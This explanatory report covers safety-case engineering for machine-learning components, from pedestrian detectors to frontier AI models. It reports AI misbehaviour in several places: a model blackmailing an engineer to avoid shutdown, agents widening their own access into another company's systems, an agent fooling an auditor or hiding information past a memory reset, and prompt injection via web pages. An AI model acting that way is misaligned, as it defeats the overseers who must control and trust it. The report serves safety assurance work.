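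An overall target can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 5% of encounters happen in low sun, a detector that misses 46% of pedestrians then and 6% at other times still misses 8% overall. Manufacturers therefore split the overall target into separate targets for each class of scenario, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe.

The encounter rate is often the weakest number in the calculation. The table keeps everything else fixed and changes only that.

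| Encounters per 10,000 hours | Tolerable misses, driver as backup | Tolerable misses, no driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 1.2 | 6.7% | 0.067% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.016% |

A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians passes if the car encounters one pedestrian per 10,000 hours, but fails at 1.2 per 10,000 hours. Showing that a detector meets a stricter target also takes more test driving. Good accident records can reduce the problem for the car with a driver, because they show how often unassisted cars hit pedestrians, which is the encounter rate multiplied by the driver's failure rate. These records don't help with the driverless car, because its target depends on the encounter rate alone.

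The encounter rate also depends on the car, since one that slows down near parked vans will meet fewer emergencies than one that doesn't. Putze and colleagues object to an earlier risk model on this ground. The driver's failure rate can change too. If drivers come to rely on the system and fail in 5 cases out of 100, the tolerable miss rate drops from 8% to 1.6%. The driver's failure rate also has to hold in the encounters the detector misses, which is doubtful when low sun dazzles both.

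Anyone judging such a calculation should check which event each number refers to. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion in terms of harm but also applies the term to hazards and hazardous behaviour. For example, a limit of once in ten million hours is much stricter for missed pedestrians than for collisions.

### Finding the hazards of a frontier model

A similar calculation for a frontier model would first need a list of hazards. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of finding hazards. Engineers already use STPA, or systems-theoretic process analysis, in aviation, rail and defence. It treats accidents as failures of control, so analysts look for ways a system could cause harm even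 when every part works as designed, and they do not need to look inside the model to do this.

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and can read its confidential code. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement. The analysis has four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Reversing it gives a constraint: the agent must not send such data out.
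2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Here it includes the agent, a weaker model that monitors it, a human auditor and a team that can shut the deployment down.
3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. The team might shut the agent down too late after an attempted theft, for instance.
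4. They work out how that could come about. Managers might want the research finished, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them.

Other scenarios from the analysis are specific to a capable model. The agent might persuade the auditor that malicious code is harmless, or leave small traces in ordinary files to carry information past a memory reset. Mylius found causes that the original sketch did not spell out, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Such an analysis need not take much work. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

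STPA suits an opaque component because it examines the arrangements around the model. It works best where the developer controls those arrangements, as in this internal deployment, and much less well once anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards. It produces no probabilities, so the developer still has to set a tolerable failure rate some other way.

### Capability thresholds and safety integrity levels

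Safety engineers express the reliability they need from a safeguard as a safety integrity level. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, defines four. A safeguard that has to act less than about once a year must fail in fewer than one in 10 demands to meet Level 1, and in fewer than one in 10,000 to meet Level 4. The illustrative detector would need Level 1 with a driver as backup and Level 3 without one. The car industry's own levels, the ASILs, set limits on the rate of random hardware failures, but for software they prescribe development methods.

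Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds them in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a developer sets its threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, a model that crosses it must have stronger filters and tighter access controls. But unlike an integrity level, the threshold does not specify how well those safeguards must work, such as whether the filters may let through one dangerous request in 100 or one in a million.

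Developers prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that reason but call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are and how well society has prepared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

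Some developers instead assess marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk relative to a baseline. This resembles the comparison with human drivers, except that the baseline can change. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. If each of five successive models increases risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks small, but the total increase is 61%. A safety case that relies on marginal risk should therefore keep the same baseline across releases.

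### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose limits that specify both a harm and its probability. For example, a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They argue that a company that releases a model accepts some risk, even if it hasn't estimated how much. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let developers compare spending on cyber risks with spending on biological ones. Ziosi and colleagues cite later guidance on quantitative risk tiers and scenario-based risk models, including papers by Caputo and colleagues and by Wisakanto and colleagues.

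The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit could also reward companies for producing low estimates. And because a general-purpose model has benefits as well as harms, whoever sets the limit has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for the benefits, on behalf of people who may disagree.

Repeating the pedestrian calculation for misuse shows how serious the estimation problem is. The encounter rate becomes the number of people who try to get help with a weapon. Nobody knows this number even roughly, and it may rise once a model is known to be useful. Attackers, unlike pedestrians, can also keep trying until the safeguard fails. If a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A tolerable miss rate per request therefore gives little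 assurance unless the number of attempts is also limited.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should set numerical limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. This is a sensible compromise for a safety case because even a rough estimate lets a reviewer see which assumptions link a capability to a level of harm, which a capability threshold alone does not show.

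Companies may also be the wrong bodies to choose the limit. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to do so for AI. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament. However, the committee can only make recommendations, and the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, so developers still choose their own limits.

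## Limiting where the component may operate

Engineers use an operational design domain (ODD) to record the conditions in which an error rate holds. The ODD defines where and when a system is designed to work and is claimed to be safe. Limiting the domain is also a safety measure, since a detector that never operates at night, for example, cannot miss anyone then.

### How engineers write the domain

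For automated driving, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets the format for describing the operational design domain. Engineers describe the domain as a hierarchy of static attributes, such as road types, junctions and zones, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and traffic. Each attribute has a list or range of permitted values, such as 0 to 50 km/h. The *operational design domain* entry in the ISO/TS 14812 vocabulary gives the example of a feature that may drive only on motorways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

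A safety case needs measurable limits, such as a maximum rainfall in millimetres per hour. If the limit were "fair weather", two engineers could disagree about whether a particular afternoon was inside the domain. Limits can also depend on one another. For example, a car might be allowed 50 km/h on a dry road but only 30 km/h in heavy rain.

The definition of the domain must also cover what happens at its edge. An emergency braking system can switch itself off and alert the driver. A driverless car needs a minimal risk condition, a safe state planned in advance, such as a stop at the roadside. Both responses take time, so the permitted domain must end before the car reaches conditions that the detector cannot handle. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, for example, a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 140 metres first. A runtime monitor must also detect when the car is leaving the domain.

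Some limits concern permission rather than ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, gives the example of a robot that can steer through a crowded hospital corridor but may not enter it at certain hours. Under the paper's scheme, exceeding either kind of limit takes an agent outside its domain and voids every guarantee that depends on that domain.

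Users also need to know the limits. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for the car industry, argues that people will misuse an automated vehicle if nobody tells them what it can and cannot do.

### The system's domain and the component's domain

A braking system and the neural network inside it each need their own domain, meaning the conditions in which they may operate. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls the system's domain the operational domain (OD) and the learned component's domain the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is more detailed because engineers use it to select training data and to check inputs during operation. The table shows both domains for the braking example, with invented limits.

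| Condition | Braking system | Pedestrian detector | Detector's range compared with the system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | City streets | City streets | The same |
| Light | Daylight | Daylight, with the sun at least 10° above the horizon | Narrower |
| Speed | 0 to 50 km/h | 0 to 60 km/h | Wider |
| Blur in the camera image | Not stated | Below a set limit | Additional |

A narrower range keeps the network to conditions in which it meets its requirements, but it leaves a gap. This system is specified to operate when the sun is 5° above the horizon, but its detector is not. Engineers have to cover the gap with another sensor, such as radar, or narrow the system's domain to match. EASA allows a wider range only in exceptional cases, where the extra training data improve the network's performance. The additional conditions mostly come from the sensor. For example, vibration can blur an image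 in weather that is acceptable for the aircraft or car as a whole.

EASA expects applicants to trace the component's operating conditions to the system's where they correspond, and to have experts in both the component and the system around it review the ranges and their dependencies. It does not prescribe a format. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), partly the work of the German Aerospace Center, proposes a table format for both sets of conditions because developers had no further guidance.

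A medical device's intended use has the same role, but it is usually written in words rather than numerical ranges. The one for IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, specifies the patients and the purpose, much like the system's domain in aviation. It does not give the conditions in which the network itself is reliable, such as the contrast of the photograph, so the maker has to establish those separately. The limits also depend more on people, because a clinic can usually photograph a patient whom the label excludes, whereas a car can be designed to keep its automation off on the wrong road.

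### What the tests cover

Suppose engineers describe the detector's domain with five attributes and give each attribute four values.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | Main road, side street, junction, marked crossing |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Daylight | Overcast, high sun, low sun, deep shade |
| Speed | Up to 15, 15–30, 30–40, 40–50 km/h |
| Traffic | Empty road, parked cars, moving traffic, stationary queue |

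Five attributes with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them on a track would be slow and expensive, so engineers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as low sun with light rain. Five attributes can be paired in 10 ways, and each pairing has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 pairs. Each test has one value for every attribute, so it covers 10 pairs. Covering all 160 therefore takes at least 16 tests, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough.

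| Test set | Pairs covered (of 160) | Triples covered (of 640) | Full combinations covered (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tests, chosen to cover all pairs | 160 (100%) | 160 (25%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| 64 tests, chosen to cover all triples | 160 (100%) | 640 (100%) | 64 (6.3%) |
| All 1,024 tests | 160 (100%) | 640 (100%) | 1,024 (100%) |

If the detector always fails when low sun meets light rain, because the wet road dazzles the camera, the 16 tests will reveal it. If it fails only when there are also parked cars, the 16 tests have a one in four chance of including that triple. Excluding combinations makes it harder to choose the tests. Banning speeds above 30 km/h in heavy rain removes 128 combinations and leaves 896. Two of the 16 tests then fall outside the domain, and their replacements must cover the permitted pairs that those two covered.

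Even passing all 1,024 tests shows only that the detector worked once in each combination. The detector from the previous section that misses 46% of pedestrians in low sun would probably pass any single low-sun test. "Light rain" also covers many kinds of rain, and a network that works in one may fail in another.

These test sets also don't cover attributes that nobody listed. The five above leave out what the pedestrian is wearing and whether the lens is dirty. Adding a sixth attribute with four values raises the number of combinations to 4,096, but covering all pairs takes only a few more tests. Pair coverage therefore lets engineers include many more attributes for the same effort, which is probably its main benefit for an opaque component.

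### The specification paradox

Engineers train a pedestrian detector on examples because they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like, yet they have to specify the conditions in which the detector works to claim it is safe. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) calls this the specification paradox.

The paradox is weaker for some attributes than for others. An engineer can measure rainfall and speed without knowing which patterns of pixels make up a person. Other parts of the domain depend on the concept that was hard to specify. Burton doubts that there is agreement on what counts as a pedestrian, where pedestrians can appear and how they behave. A child on a scooter and a worker in a manhole, for example, are hard to classify. Such cases can be described only in words, and the description may leave out a characteristic that matters.

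Burton suggests two ways to reduce the uncertainty. Engineers can require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, which avoids having to define "pedestrian" but may make the car brake for a plastic bag. Or they can restrict the car's operating domain further, for example to roads where people rarely walk, and accept a less useful product.

Test data do not resolve the paradox if they come from the same collection as the training data. If nobody photographed a wheelchair user, neither the training data nor the test data will include one. The measured accuracy can then be excellent, and correct for the data, even though the domain as written includes people missing from both sets.

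Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana University, so the share of such pairs that the network ranked wrongly rose from 6.9% to 18.5%.

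The likely reason is the hospital each image came from, an attribute that no one would have put in the domain. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other institutions, and a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. This clue therefore inflated the first score but was useless in Indiana, so part of the fall came from losing it rather than from harder images.

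An intended use such as "finding pneumonia in chest X-rays" would have covered all three institutions. The network's actual domain was narrower than that description, and only the test at a new site revealed the difference. Anyone judging a medical safety case should therefore ask how many of the test sites contributed no training data.

### A model that accepts any text

A frontier model has no obvious list of attributes, because it accepts any text and its users decide what the task is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risk without defining an operational domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise assess the risk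 of a general-purpose model separately for each intended use.

Khlaaf proposes describing a use by five groups of attributes: the field of application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. These help a team look for hazards. An assessment based on them would show, for example, why a model that drafts letters could do more damage in a law firm than in a marketing department.

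Conversation topics are much less useful as operating limits than measurable conditions, such as a car's speed being below 50 km/h, because no instrument shows whether a conversation is about law or health. A question about whether an employer can dismiss someone for taking epilepsy medicine involves both. Without clear values, engineers cannot count the possible combinations or calculate what share of them a test set covers. They also can't be sure that the system will detect when it has reached a limit.

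Ziosi and colleagues conclude that decision-makers have to look beyond intended use in any case. They also find little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system that combines parts from several vendors. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it to another sector, and a third may sell the result. Each could reasonably say that part of the risk belongs to another company's system.

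An AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions through software, is also difficult to limit because it can change the conditions it operates in. Engineers can treat rain as an external condition for a car because braking does not change the weather. An agent, however, can install a program, create an account or change a setting, so a list of its available tools that was accurate at the start of a task may be wrong an hour later.

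### Long's argument about the system boundary

Before engineers can define an operating domain, they have to decide what is part of the system and what is part of its surroundings. Austin Long's *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (November 2026) argues that for a highly capable AI, this step already raises unsolved scientific questions. Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance research community, considers these questions part of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. It is therefore unclear how to apply established safety methods to advanced AI, or whether they work for it.

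Long describes the boundary as a border on a large diagram of causes and effects. The designer draws it around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, the safety argument leaves out some risks the designer is responsible for. If it is too big, the designer has to address risks that nobody on the team can control.

Suppose a coding agent writes a script that runs every night after the agent has stopped. If the script is outside the safety case's boundary, the case may miss harm that the agent caused. If it is inside, the boundary grows whenever the agent writes another program, and the engineers cannot list in advance what they are assessing. The same problem arises when the agent leaves notes for a later session or asks another model for help.

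Long notes that safety cases also usually deal with intended use rather than adversarial use. With an ordinary product, the adversary is a person outside the system. If a model pursued aims that its developer did not share, the adversary would be the model itself, inside the system, and neither "intended use" nor "adversarial use" would describe the situation well.

Despite these difficulties, engineers do not always need a theory of agency to choose a boundary. They can include everything the developer controls, add whatever the agent creates, and revise the safety case when any of this changes. This works as long as the developer's controls hold. If the agent can get around them or persuade the people who operate them, the safety case needs a prediction of what the agent will try to do. Long's argument is therefore strongest for highly capable agents with broad access, and weaker for products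 with deliberately restricted access.

### Confining a product built on the model

A company that builds a product on a frontier model can define the operating domain that the model lacks. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks require.

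The easiest method is to tell the model to stay within its task. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests this by setting up 21 purpose-specific agents on each model and sending them requests inside and outside their domains, with some of the outside requests disguised. An agent has to accept requests inside its domain as well as refuse those outside it, since one that refused everything would be useless. The subtitle, *When Large Language Models Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!*, indicates that models of that period did poorly. Newer models may do better, but an instruction still relies on the opaque component to enforce the limit.

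Ordinary code can enforce a limit whatever the model outputs. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends this for agents that use websites. An agent that copies customer records from one site to a sales system on another should be able to reach only those two sites. A hidden instruction on a page then cannot send it to an attacker's site. The permitted sites are still a risk, because a customer may be able to put such an instruction in a record the agent has to read.

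Suppose a bus company uses a product that can look up tickets and issue refunds, while separate code limits each refund to £50 and the total to 200 refunds a day. The company can claim that the product will pay out no more than £10,000 a day, even if every decision is wrong. This claim depends on the code and the payment system, which engineers can review and test as they would ordinary software.

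The company cannot claim on this basis that the refunds go to the right people or that the product's replies are harmless. A passenger who mentions chest pain may receive bad medical advice, because the limit applies only to money and passengers can still type anything. For these hazards, the company needs evidence about the model's behaviour or must replace free text with a fixed set of replies.

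Permissions also need checking in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, although neither permission alone would allow it. Restricting an agent to a tool that runs any command barely limits it, since the agent can use that tool to do most of what the computer can do.

The restrictions must also be out of the agent's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that in many current agents the model, its tools, its memory and its access to files all operate within a single trust domain, with no protected barrier between them. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user, whom the operating system keeps away from its core. A safety case that relies on confinement has to show that such a barrier exists and that it holds against a capable model. This is hard to show. For example, Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures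 Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) recounts that in 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation expanded their own access and got into systems run by another company, Hugging Face.

Even a sound safety case for the bus company's refund product covers only that product. The same model may be available elsewhere as a general assistant, and someone who wants help with a weapon will use that instead. The model's developer therefore has to address this hazard in its own safety case, although the bus company can leave it out.

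## Checking the data and the training in place of the code

Once engineers have defined the operating domain, they know which conditions the training data must cover. EASA uses "learning assurance" to mean planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

### The W-shaped process

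Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. On the way down they split requirements into smaller pieces until they can write code, and on the way up they test each piece against its requirement. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers prepare data, train a model and verify it on the development computers. In the second, they convert the model to run on the target hardware and verify it again there. EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a network that spots other aircraft.

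The table applies the same steps to the pedestrian detector.

| Step | Evidence it leaves | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements on the component and its data | A reviewed list, traced to the system's requirements | An omission, such as wheelchair users |
| Collection and labelling | Source of each image, labelling instructions, label checks | Gaps in the data and wrong labels |
| Splitting the data | A record of which images went into which set | Test images that are near copies of training images |
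| Planning the training | Network design, training method and pass marks, set in advance | A pass mark lowered after a poor result |
| Training | Settings, training curves, results on validation data | Overfitting, or a result nobody can reproduce |
| Verifying the trained model | Results on test data, with added noise, and in fog and unfamiliar scenes | Failure on new images |
| Conversion to the target hardware | A list of every change, with permitted tolerances | A change that alters the network's answers |
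| Re-verification on that hardware | The same tests repeated, plus running times | Differences in arithmetic, or answers that come too late |
| Independent check of the record | Confirmation that tests cover every requirement and every pair of domain attributes | A skipped step or an untested condition |

### Data, labels and independent tests

EASA wants applicants to check that their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain. One way to check is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. The five attributes in the previous section give 1,024 boxes, so 200,000 images would average 195 per box, but some boxes could still be empty. Data are representative if conditions appear in the same proportions as in real use.

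These two aims conflict, because a complete set needs plenty of images of rare conditions and a representative set has few. Engineers can collect extra images of rare conditions and weight the test results by how often each condition occurs. Standard statistical tests can compare how often simple attributes, such as time of day, occur in the data and in reality. But nobody can list every background that might appear in an image, so EASA accepts that completeness remains partly a matter of expert judgement.

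Labelling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a network's error rate. The driverless car in the earlier example must miss no more than 8 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. If the labellers overlooked the pedestrian in 1 of every 100 test encounters, the labels omit 100 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and engineers cannot use them to confirm that the car meets its limit. They can re-examine every case in which the network and the label disagree, but they will not find the pedestrians that both the network and the labellers missed.

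Engineers divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for measuring the final result. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two. For video, that rule is too weak if engineers apply it frame by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They should put all the frames from a drive in the same set.

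A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the detector fails and the team changes its data or settings in response, the next score on the same images will tend to be too favourable. EASA warns that the team may then need a new test set, and Cima and colleagues note that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees unless the team carefully controls how the set is used. Anyone judging a safety case should ask how many times the developers looked at the test results before the final run.

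### From the training computer to the car

EASA also expects applicants to check that small changes in the training data, or different random starting weights, do not produce a very different network. If one training run in five produces a poor detector, the team can still release a good one, but retraining may not produce another good one.

The computer in a car or aircraft usually has less memory than the one used for training, and may do its arithmetic differently. Engineers remove the parts of the model that only training needs, change its file format and may store its weights with fewer digits. Even a tiny difference in the model's output can matter near a threshold. If the detector reports a pedestrian whenever its score exceeds 0.5, a score of 0.5003 on the training computer could become 0.4998 in the car, and the car would miss that person.

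EASA therefore sends any change that affects behaviour back to the first V for verification. For the remaining changes, the applicant must show that the model keeps its properties. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what must stay the same. Graphics processors are harder to assess because existing aviation guidance does not cover their complex internal timing.

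The FAA has a more basic objection to this kind of evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft standard ED-324, which uses the same W shape, emphasises the development process over the finished component. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure and the model's sensitivity to small changes in input. The objection is reasonable, because a flawless development record shows that the team looked for errors in the right places but doesn't allow a reviewer to calculate a collision rate.

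### AMLAS and good machine learning practice

The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers much of the same work in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a template argument in goal structuring notation, which engineers fill in with their own evidence. The completed templates form part of the safety case, whereas a team following EASA's process has to build the argument from the objectives it has met.

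Neither document can replace the other. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared seven standards and guidelines, including AMLAS and EASA's concept paper, with the objectives then planned for the aviation standard. Only three of the seven covered more than half of those objectives.

Medical regulators have a shorter list, the ten principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued in 2021. An international forum of regulators published its own version in 2025. The principles call for data that represent the intended patients and for test data that are independent of the training data. They list the patient, the method of acquiring the data and the site as possible sources of dependence. A developer who followed that advice would have tested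 the pneumonia network from the previous section at a new hospital. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* describes a separate specification that covers data management in more detail, from planning to decommissioning.

### How much a test score guarantees

A generalisation bound limits the difference between the error rate engineers measure and the true rate, and EASA requires applicants to provide one. For a test set of n independent samples that nobody used in training, the two rates differ by at most

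√( ln(2/d) / 2n )

with probability 1 − d. With 100,000 samples and d = 0.05, ln(2/d) is 3.69. Dividing by 200,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in such a test, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7.43%, which meets the 8% target for the car with a driver.

The same test is far too coarse to support a claim of one error in a million, because its margin is more than 4,000 times the claimed rate. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion samples. Sharper formulas for rare errors require fewer, but supporting the claim would still take about three million samples, even if the test found no failures.

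Both figures assume independent samples. If 100,000 frames come from 100 drives and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, the test provides little more information than 100 independent samples, and the margin grows to about 14 percentage points. The bound also assumes that the test data have the same mix of conditions as real use.

Another family of bounds uses the training data instead of a separate test set. These bounds depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a type of model can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. In the version EASA quotes, a VC dimension of D and n training examples give a margin of

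√( (D ln(2n/D) + ln(1/d)) / n )

For a VC dimension D of 10,000 and a million examples, the margin is 23 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. A network with millions of weights will usually have a much larger VC dimension. EASA concludes that these bounds are often too loose for large networks, and for now it points applicants to bounds based on a large test set.

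### What formal verification has proved

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed to select advice such as "strong left". The original design stores this advice in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

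*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to verify these networks. Once engineers know which neurons output their total and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check. The difficulty is that each ACAS Xu network had 300 such neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Solvers can rule out most combinations by calculating limits on each neuron's total. Suppose a neuron subtracts its second input from its first, and in the region under study the first input ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 3. The total is always between −3 and −1, so the neuron outputs zero throughout the region and the solver can skip the other case. The solver still has to split into cases any neuron whose total could be positive or negative, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

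Researchers used Reluplex to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated region, but it doesn't show that the network gives the right advice elsewhere.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, dealt with that gap for two simplified open-source versions of the system. They compared the network with the original table at every point on a grid and stored the points it got wrong in a small extra table, which the system checks first. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data and the combination was correct at every grid point, but correctness is not guaranteed between the points. The method works because the original table gives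 the right answer for every entry, and no such table exists for a pedestrian detector.

Verification tools now handle much larger networks, but they prove much narrower statements about them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. For an image classifier, a typical task is to prove that changing one given image by less than a set amount cannot alter its label. Such a proof shows that the detector is stable around one photograph of a pedestrian, but not that it is stable around the next photograph or that the original label was right. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

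Rounding weakens even these proofs, because many tools model exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another produced a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. An engineer who relies on a proof must therefore show that it holds for the arithmetic of the target hardware.

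### Frontier models and data that nobody specified

Developers first train a frontier model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. They filter this collection, but they do not assemble it to meet a requirement on the model's behaviour. They have no defined domain against which to check its completeness, and most of the text has no label to verify. Data that passes screening can still cause harmful behaviour.

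Some of the W-shaped process still applies. A developer can record where the data came from, control versions, and keep test data separate. The second V applies best. A developer who compresses a model so that it needs less computing power can give the original and compressed versions the same inputs and compare the results.

EASA expects anyone who uses an off-the-shelf model to analyse and deactivate the functions they do not need. They can do this for a network with separate outputs for cars and pedestrians. But a frontier model has no complete list of functions, and a bus company that uses one cannot switch off the model's knowledge of chemistry as a separate part.

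The formula for test samples applies to a frontier model. If a developer draws 100,000 conversations at random from real use and can judge each one reliably, it can estimate the rate of bad replies to within 0.43 percentage points. The estimate holds only while people keep using the model in the same way, so it gives little assurance against attackers. Formal verification offers less, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful replies from harmless ones.

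Developers rely on later training, often called alignment training, to make the model behave as they intend. They can give it examples of good behavior, but these cover only a tiny share of the situations it will meet. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the model also behaves well in situations the examples don't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It attributes the bad behaviour of earlier models to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the relevant training was chat, whereas the dilemmas had the model using software tools by itself. A completeness check would look for this kind of gap if someone had listed tool use as part of the domain.

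The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. Training instead on conversations in which the model advised people on their ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement as the larger set with 1/28 as much data. These conversations were much less like the test, but training on them also led to better results on a broader assessment of conduct.

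For a safety case, the comparison between released models matters more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way. The near-zero score was misleading for the same reason as a detector's score on test images that resemble its training images. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

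Checking only the alignment data is also not enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. A reviewer who approved the fine-tuning data and checked nothing else would have approved both models.

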